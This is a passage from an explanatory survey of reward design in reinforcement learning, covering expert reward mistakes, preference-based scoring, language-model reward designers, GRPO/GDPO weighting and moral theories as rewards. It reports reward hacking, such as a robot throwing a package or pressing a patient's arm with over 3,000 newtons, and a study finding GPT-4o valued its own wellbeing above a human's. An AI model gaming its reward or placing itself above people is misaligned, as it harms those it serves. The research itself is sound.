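| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that, ignoring ties, a reward function that beats another at one discount factor has only about a 54% chance of beating it at the other. Some reward functions gave very different results when the discount factor or algorithm changed. One led to about 94,000 steps without hunger over all of training at a discount factor of 0.8, and about 13,000 at 0.99. Another averaged 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C.

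The discount factor results are the least surprising, since changing the discount factor can change which behaviour is best. Many of the 5,196 reward functions were also combinations no designer would choose. The comparison of algorithms is more worrying, since experts wrote all 107 of its reward functions, and each made the right behaviour optimal at least when the food and water were close together.

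### How experts went wrong

The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to set up an agent for the same task. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and on average tried about four reward functions each. The ten best participants would each win a $10 bonus.

The submitted rewards made the right behaviour optimal in 83% of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners. Overfitting was also common. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the adjacent-corner layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person's discarded reward averaged 138,092 with DDQN, while the one they submitted averaged 1,031.

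Most of the experts (83%) scored each situation by how good it seemed, without working out how the scores would add up over time. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these scores is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step, even though the scores rank the situations in an order that sounds reasonable.

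Roughly adding up the rewards from one complete trip would have exposed the mistake before any training. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent earns 2.7 points on the way there if it doesn't get thirsty, earns about 10 while it eats, and loses about 9 on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty. That is about 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

The study covers one toy task with an obvious true score, and seven of the participants were undergraduates. Still, designers who struggle with four numbers are unlikely to do better with the many terms of a driving reward.

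### Scoring a reward against an expert's preferences

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* gives designers a score to tune against that doesn't require training an agent. An expert watches pairs of runs and says which run in each pair is better. The coefficient then measures how well the returns under a proposed reward agree with those choices. If there are no ties, it is

(agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

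so it ranges from −1 to 1. The CARLA reward ranks success above parking and success above a crash, both correctly, but wrongly ranks a crash above parking. Its score on those three pairs is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

In the experiment, 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. Five participants saw the returns for both clips in each pair, and the other six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts for the first group and 63% for the second. The second group also reported a 30% lower workload, although it changed the weights almost as often as the first.

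The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with five people in one group and six in the other, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The first group could also have worked out the coefficient from the returns on their screens. If the effect is real, it comes from having one summary number to improve.

Tuning against the coefficient removes one cause of overfitting, because no learning algorithm is involved. But a designer can still overfit to the 15 pairs or to one expert's taste. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the coefficient, warns that it could mislead designers if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. The coefficient also doesn't measure the size of differences when the pairs are single runs. In the 10 km example, crash scores of −45 and −800,000 both give a perfect coefficient of 1. To tell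 them apart, the expert would have to compare gambles, for example by choosing between staying parked and a 1% chance of a crash. The 2025 paper allows for such comparisons, but the Lunar Lander study used only single clips.

A modified version, Soft-TAC, lets a program fit the reward to the expert's choices. Each pair can add or subtract at most one point, so a single wrong label can't dominate the result. In three standard simulated tasks, Soft-TAC did at least as well as the usual method for learning rewards from preferences.

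### Language models as reward designers

Language models can now design reward functions by trial and error. In Eureka, a 2023 system, a language model writes several reward functions in code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using statistics from training. The resulting agents often complete the task in unintended ways. For instance, a humanoid robot trained with Eureka threw a package it was supposed to push.

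*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that uses a model to watch trained agents and revise their reward function. RDA splits an instruction into subtasks and writes candidate rewards as weighted sums, with a term for each subtask. It trains an agent on each candidate, scores videos of the agents on every subtask, then keeps the best reward and rewrites it. On the package task, which involved moving a box, an early agent pushed the box by leaning its torso on it. RDA then multiplied the reward for moving the box by a measure of contact with both hands, so pushing without both hands no longer earned that reward.

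The table shows average results on 12 tabletop tasks and four tasks for a simulated humanoid. Alignment is a separate AI model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the agent's behaviour followed the instruction.

| Reward from | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
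| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |

RDA can still overfit a reward to the learning algorithm, because it keeps that algorithm fixed and judges candidate rewards only by the videos that result from training with it. The eight driving teams described the same process, but RDA designs rewards faster. Lee and colleagues report results for only one learning algorithm, so their experiments don't show whether RDA's rewards work with others.

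*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six automated designers, including RDA and Eureka, on up to 21 robot tasks. It held the algorithm fixed for each group of tasks, so it doesn't test for this kind of overfitting either. On ten manipulation tasks, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Agents often got better scores anyway, so the search was finding rewards that were easier to learn from but no closer to the benchmark's definition of the task.

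High scores sometimes came from behaviour nobody would want. Two of the researchers rated videos of humanoids trained to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

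A model that judges videos might not detect that force, and neither might people. The raters' judgements of whether an agent had completed its task correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks that involved assisting a patient. The researchers recommend giving the judge the measurements it needs, such as contact force or speed, as well as the video.

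Designers who use these systems can test for overfitting by training a few agents on the final reward with a second algorithm. This takes little compute compared with the search, which trained 40 agents per run for most of the methods in the comparison. Since the rewards are ordinary code, a designer can also calculate the return for a crash and for staying parked before accepting the reward.

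## Whether trained agents follow the weights they are given

A trained agent can trade one attribute for another at a rate its designer never chose, even if the reward function passed every check before training. An attribute's written weight is its number in the reward formula, while its effective weight is how much it influences what the agent learns. The effective weight depends on the written weight, the training algorithm and how much the attribute varies between the agent's attempts. Most of the recent evidence on how the two weights differ comes from language models, which developers often train on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers.

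### How group-based training turns scores into a signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. Training then makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push is called the advantage:

advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

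The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up first and apply the formula to the totals.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for being short. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. Training therefore reinforces an answer that earns both points no more strongly than an answer that earns one.

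Their method, GDPO, applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

In the second row, the better answer gets 0.71 for being correct and another 0.71 for being short. GDPO then rescales the sums across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the signal larger.

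Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a small model that was learning to call software tools. Over five training runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A simpler fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. This gives advantages of ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2, but models trained this way never learned the format.

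### Normalising changes the weights

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation also changes its effective weight. Suppose correctness and brevity have equal written weights, and a group has four answers. One is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and one is long and wrong. The first three have the same total reward, so GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the correct answer and 0.37 to each short one, because correct answers are rarer than short ones in this group.

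In general, the effective weight of a reward under GDPO is its written weight divided by its standard deviation within the group. It therefore varies from question to question. If four answers are almost equally clear, with scores between 0.50 and 0.51, those tiny differences can count as much as the difference between right and wrong. (This is the problem of scales and ranges again, with a new range for every question.)

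Without separate normalisation, the reward that varies most dominates. *APEX* (2026) calls this "variance hijacking" and gives an example from an image generator trained with equal weights on four rewards. Accuracy at rendering legible text, which varied a lot between images, rose from 0.59 to 0.88, while the aesthetic score rose only from 5.39 to 5.51. When the researchers normalised each reward and adjusted the weights during training, text accuracy reached 0.83 and the aesthetic score 5.92. These figures come from single training runs. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already found that GRPO could improve one objective to the detriment of the others, and proposed reweighting rewards by their variance so that all contribute evenly.

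Having each attribute contribute evenly to the reward is a reasonable default for a designer who has no view about the trade-off. A designer who has carefully chosen a weight for each attribute would not want this, because normalising by variance replaces those weights with others that depend on what the model writes.

### Changing the weight on answer length

Liu and colleagues also tested directly whether changing a weight changes behaviour. They trained the model DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and a second reward for staying within 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length.

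On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for US school students, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share did not rise consistently as the weight fell, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being much easier to learn than mathematics. A model can shorten any answer by stopping earlier, but it has no similarly simple way to make an answer correct. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, and correctness dropped at the same time.

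GDPO's normalisation may also contribute. Suppose that late in training a model writes 16 answers to a question. Eight are correct, and 15 are within the length limit. The one long answer is correct, so its advantage on correctness is 0.97. But because it is the only long answer, its advantage on length is −3.75.

| Weight on length | Combined advantage of the long, correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.78 |
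| 0.5 | −0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 |

At a weight of 0.5, the written reward gives this answer a total of 1, slightly above the group's average of 0.97, but training still makes the answer less likely. Training starts to make it more likely only when the weight falls to about a quarter, where Liu and colleagues also saw behaviour change.

Even a perfect learner, however, would produce part of this result. Suppose a short answer to a question is right with probability p and a long one with probability q. With a length weight of w, short answers score p + w on average and long ones score q, so a long answer scores better only if it raises the chance of being right by more than w. At a weight of 0.5, that is 50 percentage points. Before this training, the model exceeded the length limit on 85.6% of AIME answers and got 55.4% right. After training with equal weights under GDPO, it exceeded the limit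 on 0.2% and got 53.1% right. This comparison is rough because training changed more than length, but it suggests that long answers rarely add anything like 50 points. If so, the best policy on most questions is the same at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that models ignore their weights, but it is good evidence that halving a weight doesn't halve an attribute's influence on behaviour.

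### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Liu and colleagues then changed the reward so that the model earned the length reward only for correct answers. With equal weights, this had a much larger effect than adjusting the length weight.

| Training on AIME | Correct | Over-long |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
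| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under GDPO, the conditional reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points, and over-long answers rose from almost none to about one in eight. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of over-long answers, so the weight became a more usable control.

The conditional reward gets these results by changing the trade-off, as the total scores for each kind of answer show.

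| Answer | Separate rewards | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Separate, equally weighted rewards for correctness and shortness give a short wrong answer as much as a long right one. The conditional reward is a product, correctness × (1 + w × shortness), so a wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is.

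Under the conditional reward, a long answer has a higher expected score than a short one when q is more than (1 + w) times p. Suppose the model gets a hard question right 10% of the time with a short answer (p) and 30% of the time with a long one (q). At equal weights, the short answer has the higher expected score under separate rewards, 1.1 to 0.3, but the long answer has the higher one under the conditional reward, 0.3 to 0.2. On an easy question, with chances of 90% and 95%, the short answer scores higher under both. The results on MATH, an easier set of problems that the model already got right about 94% of the time, fit this pattern. There, the conditional reward under GDPO left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of over-long answers only from 0.1% to 1.4%.

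Whether the conditional reward is better depends on what the designer wanted. A student who checks every answer may be happy to wait longer for a right one. A company that pays for each token would rather have a short wrong answer than a long wrong one, but the conditional reward gives both the same score. It also fails to express the trade-off of a designer who wanted brevity to matter half as much as correctness whether or not the answer is right, though on reflection few people would want a quick wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

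Designers can attach conditions in other ways. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, trained models to caption images and gave the reward for good writing only if the caption's length was within a set range of a reference caption's. They avoided a steady penalty for differing from the reference length because it could push the model towards that length too early in training. Within the range, a caption's length does not directly affect its reward.

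The designer also has to find out which reward is easiest for the agent to optimize. In the tool-calling runs in *SAW* (2026), the reward for correctness levelled off quickly while the reward for format was still changing, although one might expect the opposite.

### When objectives interfere with each other

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested whether better ways of combining rewards would solve the problem. They used nine established methods to train models to be accurate, concise and clear on mathematics problems. Five combine the rewards, and four combine the directions in which each reward would change the model.

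Eight of the nine methods made the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from its peak. The ninth method failed to learn. When the same procedure was applied to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer model of similar size, most methods improved all three objectives, and only the plain weighted sum sacrificed accuracy. The same weights can therefore produce different trade-offs in different models.

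Lu and Jiang explain the declines with a rule about covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. For a small training step of size η,

change in an objective ≈ η × covariance of that objective's reward with the combined score

where the covariance is taken over the answers the model currently gives. If accurate answers tend to have lower combined scores than inaccurate ones, a step that raises the combined score lowers accuracy.

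Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question. One is right but long and muddled, and scores 1 for accuracy and 0.1 each for brevity and clarity, a total of 1.2. The other is wrong but short and clear, and scores 0 for accuracy and 0.7 each for brevity and clarity, a total of 1.4. In Lu and Jiang's idealised version of training, each step with η = 1 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by e^0.2, or about 1.22. If the model starts by giving each answer half the time, it gives the wrong one 88% of the time after ten steps and 98% after twenty.

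So far, the model is doing what its reward weights imply. But an answer that was right, short and clear would score 2.4 and beat both. If the model gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has about a 0.16% chance of including it, so training will rarely reinforce it. In support of this, Lu and Jiang find that training can stall near solutions that favour the easy objectives when the model gives the best answer a low probability. This may help explain why two models respond differently to the same reward.

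The proposed remedy, COVER, raises the weight on an objective when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On one set of mathematics problems, final accuracy was 43.5% with COVER and 35.8% with the plain weighted sum, although accuracy with COVER still fell from its peak. Where the objectives were already improving together, COVER ended at most 0.02 below the plain sum on any of them. Using COVER means giving up control of the weights for some protection against the collapse of one objective, which is worthwhile if the weights were guesses.

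GDPO doesn't remove the problem either. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still combines the rewards into one signal before updating the model, so conflicting preferences can still interfere with each other. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds a correction for correlations between rewards and shows that the correction can work with GDPO, but doesn't claim that it always improves on GDPO.

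### Training several policies and choosing later

If a weight's effect on behaviour is hard to predict, the designer can train several policies with different weights and let people choose between them based on how each one behaves. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) describe a user who thinks helpfulness is three times as important as harmlessness, and who might set weights of 0.75 and 0.25 but find that the model doesn't behave as intended. Comparing finished policies is easier because the user doesn't have to know what the weights will do.

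Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) explain in *SURF* why evenly spaced weights, the obvious choice, usually give unevenly spaced behaviour. They compare the weight to a dial that moves a point along the Pareto front at an uneven speed, so a small turn in one place can move the point further than a large turn in another.

A simple case shows how uneven this can be. Suppose a model can give a helpful answer or a cautious one. One reward gives 1 point for helpful answers and the other gives 1 point for cautious ones. The model starts by giving each half the time, and a penalty of strength β discourages it from changing its behaviour, as is common in training language models. With a weight of w on helpfulness, the best probability of a helpful answer is

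1 / (1 + e^(−(2w − 1)/β))

If β is 0.1, policies trained with weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give helpful answers about 0%, 0.7%, 50%, 99.3% and 100% of the time, so the five training runs produce only three noticeably different policies. Getting helpful answers 25% and 75% of the time requires weights of about 0.445 and 0.555.

Most problems have no formula like this, so SURF estimates the right weights by training policies at a few weights and measuring how far apart their results are. It then uses those distances to choose new weights whose results should be more evenly spaced along the front. In tests that included language models, this covered the front more evenly than the alternatives for the same amount of training. With a weighted sum, however, SURF can only reach policies that score best under some set of weights, and what counts as "evenly spaced" depends on the units of each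 objective.

Kim and colleagues' algorithm, PALM, looks for a small portfolio of policies in which every possible set of weights has at least one policy that scores close to the best. A small portfolio can be enough because a policy trained for one set of weights also scores well under similar weights. PALM lays out a grid of weights, trains a policy only when the existing ones can't be shown to cover a point on the grid, and then removes redundant policies.

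The method's proven limit on portfolio size is loose. For two rewards and a tolerance of 20% plus a small fixed amount, the limit can exceed 500 policies. In practice, the search trained far fewer policies than the grid had points, and its portfolios generally came closer to the best scores than same-sized portfolios built from evenly spaced or random weights.

The settlement needs a portfolio of only two plans, Balanced and Growth. On the fixed scales, where survival runs from 0 to 100 people, Balanced never scores more than 0.02 below Cautious, whatever the weights, so every settler has a plan within 0.02 of their best score. But a settler who cares only about survival would object to losing Cautious, because 0.02 on that scale is two people's lives. The designer should check what a tolerance means in each attribute's own units before removing any plan.

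### Measuring the trade-offs that models show

To choose among trained policies, a designer needs a way to find out what trade-offs they make. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure these trade-offs in language models whose developers had never specified how much most of the outcomes should count.

Researchers gave each model pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or a ceramic mug, and asked which it preferred. They asked about each pair 20 times, reversing the order half the time, and fitted a utility to each outcome so that larger gaps in utility meant more consistent choices. GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random.

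To get exchange rates, they fitted a curve to each kind of good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the quantity. Suppose a is 1 for both American and Japanese lives, b is 0 for American lives and b is 2.3 for Japanese lives. Saving one Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so does saving ten Americans, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's answers implied roughly this rate. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

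These numbers are alarming, but the logarithm makes them sensitive to small changes in b. In the example, a shift of only 0.7 would double or halve the exchange rate. The questions also describe each outcome separately, without specifying that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model might therefore be judging which piece of news is better rather than deciding whom to save.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio of utilities across the five contexts was 2.47 times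 the smallest. For pairs that set money against a human life, it was 1.89 times. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

Comparing the largest of five estimates with the smallest exaggerates the typical difference between two contexts, which was a factor of about 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues also compared ratios of utilities instead of the quantities that would be valued equally, so their figures can't be compared directly with the figure of ten American lives. But their result still undermines the idea that a model places one fixed value on a life.

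Models' preferences also appear unstable in studies of more ordinary trade-offs. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what models acting as travel assistants would pay for various features. Larger models gave meaningful prices, but these were generally higher than human ones and shifted with the prompt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices changed with how the options were presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had raised a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values, whose results may come from the design of the survey. This instability matters for building rewards because developers often use a language model's judgements as the scores for training another model. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one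 stable utility function in dollars can reproduce such judgements and, as its title indicates, finds that it cannot.

A stable preference between described outcomes might still have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-back choices. They then set the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for an outcome the model favoured 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were told to try hard, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so they could detect real differences.

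That result is about effort, however, and a model that doesn't work harder to save Japanese lives might still favour them when asked to allocate medicine. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Neither experiment had a model make a real allocation.

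The settlement's designer can run a more direct test, because equal weights on the fixed scales set the price of a life at $100,000. The designer can put the trained agent in simulated situations where spending money saves one settler, and raise the cost until the agent stops paying. If it stops at $40,000, the agent has learned a price less than half the one it was given. The designer should repeat the test with fires, floods and illnesses, since the agent may have learned a different price for each.

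## Moral theories written as reward functions

An agent that has learned exactly how much wealth its designer would give up to save a life can still treat the settlers unfairly. Its reward function counts the survivors and adds up everyone's wellbeing and wealth, but these totals don't record who gets what. Suppose one plan gives two settlers wellbeing scores of 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. If both settlers survive and their total wealth is the same under either plan, the two plans get the same reward whatever the weights on survival, wellbeing and wealth. To make the agent prefer the second plan, the designer has to change how the reward function combines different people's outcomes.

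### Combining people instead of attributes

Suppose the agent first combines each settler's wellbeing and wealth into one welfare score. It has three plans for two settlers, Ana and Ben.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum of square roots | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 9 | 1 | 10 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 4.32 | 3.5 |
| Equal | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.24 | 4.5 |

Adding up the scores corresponds to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare, and it selects Lopsided. Adding up the square roots corresponds to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Raising someone from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to that sum, while raising someone from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17, so this rule selects Middle. Comparing the lower scores is a maximin rule, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls. It makes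 the worst-off person as well off as possible, and it selects Equal.

Fixed weights on people favour particular people, regardless of who is worse off. If Ana's welfare has a weight of 0.43 and Ben's 0.57, Middle wins with 4.58, and it also wins under the square roots. But a fourth plan that gives Ana 1 and Ben 9 would score 5.56 under the fixed weights, well above the others, even though it leaves Ana much worse off. Under the square roots, it would score 4.00, the same as a plan that gives Ana 9 and Ben 1.

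Each formula leaves out much of its theory. Utilitarians disagree about what welfare is and about whether to maximise its total or its average. A third settler with a score of 1 would raise the total but lower the average. Some utilitarians apply the theory to general rules instead of single acts. Harsanyi's theorem gives utilitarians an argument for the sum, but defenders of the other two formulas can reject its assumptions.

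The square root is only one of the functions a prioritarian could use. Raising each score to the power 0.9 instead selects Lopsided, and using −1/x selects Equal, so the designer has to decide how much priority to give the worse off. The result also depends on where zero is set. Adding 20 points to every score makes the square-root version select Lopsided, even though the gaps between people stay the same.

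The maximin formula differs most from its source. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not single decisions. He compared people's shares of things like income and opportunity instead of their welfare, and he applied his principle only after equal liberties and fair opportunities were in place. An agent that maximised the lowest welfare score in the settlement could spend the whole treasury on tiny improvements for one incurably ill settler.

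A reward can also favour some people without its designer intending it. In *ME*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace hand-set moral rewards with models that experts already use. One of their rewards, which they call utilitarian, guides a drone that drops disaster aid. It multiplies a place's predicted deaths, people affected and cost of damage. For a small place with few people, raising GDP from 0 to 100 units in their equations lowers predicted deaths and people affected by about 5% each but more than triples the predicted cost of damage. The product also more than triples, so the drone goes to the richer of two such places with equal populations.

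### Rewards for duties and virtues

Some moral theories focus on duty or character rather than welfare. Deontological theories, such as Immanuel Kant's, hold that people have duties to do or avoid certain acts. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, is about what kind of character to have. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed attempts to make reinforcement-learning agents behave ethically. They classed about a dozen papers as deontological and a similar number as consequentialist, meaning that outcomes determine which acts are right. Only four used virtue ethics. "Consequentialist" was partly a default label for papers that didn't explicitly encode rules or norms.

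In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) wrote rewards for all three kinds of theory and trained agents on them in simple two-player games. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The table shows the reward each kind of agent receives instead of these payoffs.

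| Agent | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (own payoff) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian (sum of payoffs) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 or 0 | −5 or 0 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Half equality, half kindness | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In Tennant and colleagues' work, the deontological agent loses 5 points if it defects when the other player cooperated in the previous round. They treat equality and kindness as two virtues. To calculate the equality reward, they divide the gap between the players' payoffs by the sum of those payoffs and subtract the result from 1. For the mixed agent, they scale the kindness reward to 1 and then average it with the equality reward.

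The agents could see only the two players' previous moves. Each pair learned over 10,000 rounds, and the researchers ran every pairing 100 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent learned to defect against everyone. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents learned to cooperate with everyone. They did well together, but the selfish agent exploited them in every run.

The utilitarian agent does best by cooperating even with a player who always defects. Cooperating raises the sum of the payoffs by 1 whatever the other player does, although it lowers the agent's own payoff against a defector from 2 to 1. The deontological agent's cooperation with such a player is harder to explain, because the agent never risks a penalty and both moves always earn 0. It probably cooperates because of how the program chooses between equally good moves, not because of the duty in its reward.

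The equality agent did worst of the moral agents, even at producing equality. Two equality agents ended up defecting against each other in half of the runs, and they exploited the more cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues found that the equality agents had not finished learning and slowly became cooperative in longer runs. But the reward does little to encourage cooperation, because it scores mutual defection as highly as mutual cooperation, even though both players get less. Philosophers raise a similar problem, the levelling-down objection, against valuing equality for its own sake.

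How much the moral agents lost out depended on the game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players, even the selfish agent reached mutual cooperation with the four cooperative agents in over 40% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation gives the highest reward, it did so in over 55%.

In all three games, the deontological, kind and mixed agents achieved totals as high as the utilitarian agent's. The games show that four different reward functions can produce the same conduct, but not which theory a designer should prefer. A better test would use a situation where the theories disagree, such as when an agent must break a promise to one person to help two others.

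### Moral rewards for language models

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used deontological and utilitarian rewards to train a small language model on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the new strategies carried over to other games. But the model trained with the utilitarian reward cooperated in every game, even where cooperating lowered the players' total payoff. Cooperating had always maximised that total in training, and the model learned the simpler rule of always cooperating.

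*Inverse Reward Design* tries to correct this weakness. *MoralReason* (2025) adds that training took many steps and that the test games resembled the training game, so it is hard to tell how far the moral strategy generalises.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a method that needs no reward during training. The researchers calculated the best moves under two utility functions and trained GPT-4o to copy them. One function was purely selfish. The other, called *homo moralis*, comes from behavioural economics and mixes the agent's actual payoff with the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does:

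utility = (1 − κ) × actual payoff + κ × payoff if everyone did the same

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting always raises the actual payoff by 1, but universal cooperation gives each player 1 more than universal defection. The agent therefore cooperates when κ is above 0.5. This reward function is closer than a penalty for defecting would be to Kant's test, which asks whether you could want everyone to act on your principle. But it still turns the test into a comparison of payoffs, which Kant would have rejected.

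The advantage of all these methods is that people can read the principle and argue with it. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) recommends combining written principles with learning for roughly this reason. Fixed rules can contradict each other or miss a case, while an agent that infers morality entirely from human feedback may learn to exploit errors in the feedback.

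### Character as something that lasts

The kindness reward scores each kind act separately. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) argues that a virtue is a disposition that lasts when incentives, partners or circumstances change. On this view, 10,000 rounds of cooperation are weak evidence of kindness if every round earned 5 points. A better test would change the incentives or the other player and measure how much cooperation remains.

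One proposal they discuss, affinity-based reinforcement learning, starts from a description of how a virtuous agent would act. The designer writes down how often such an agent would take each action, and training penalises the squared difference between those probabilities and the agent's own. Suppose a virtuous agent would be honest 90% of the time, lying earns g more points than honesty, and the penalty has strength λ. As long as the result is between 0 and 1, the agent's best probability of honesty is

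0.9 − g / (2λ)

With λ at 5, the agent is honest 80% of the time when a lie gains 1 point and 70% of the time when a lie gains 2. When a lie gains 9 points, the agent always lies. The penalty makes the agent tend towards honesty, but a large enough incentive removes that tendency. Ghasemi and Crowley think this shouldn't happen to a virtue.

They suggest training agents among others whose conduct is at least partly good, so that habits spread by imitation. They acknowledge that all these methods may again reduce ethical guidance to a single number. If so, they think the problem may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

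### Simulated societies of utilitarians

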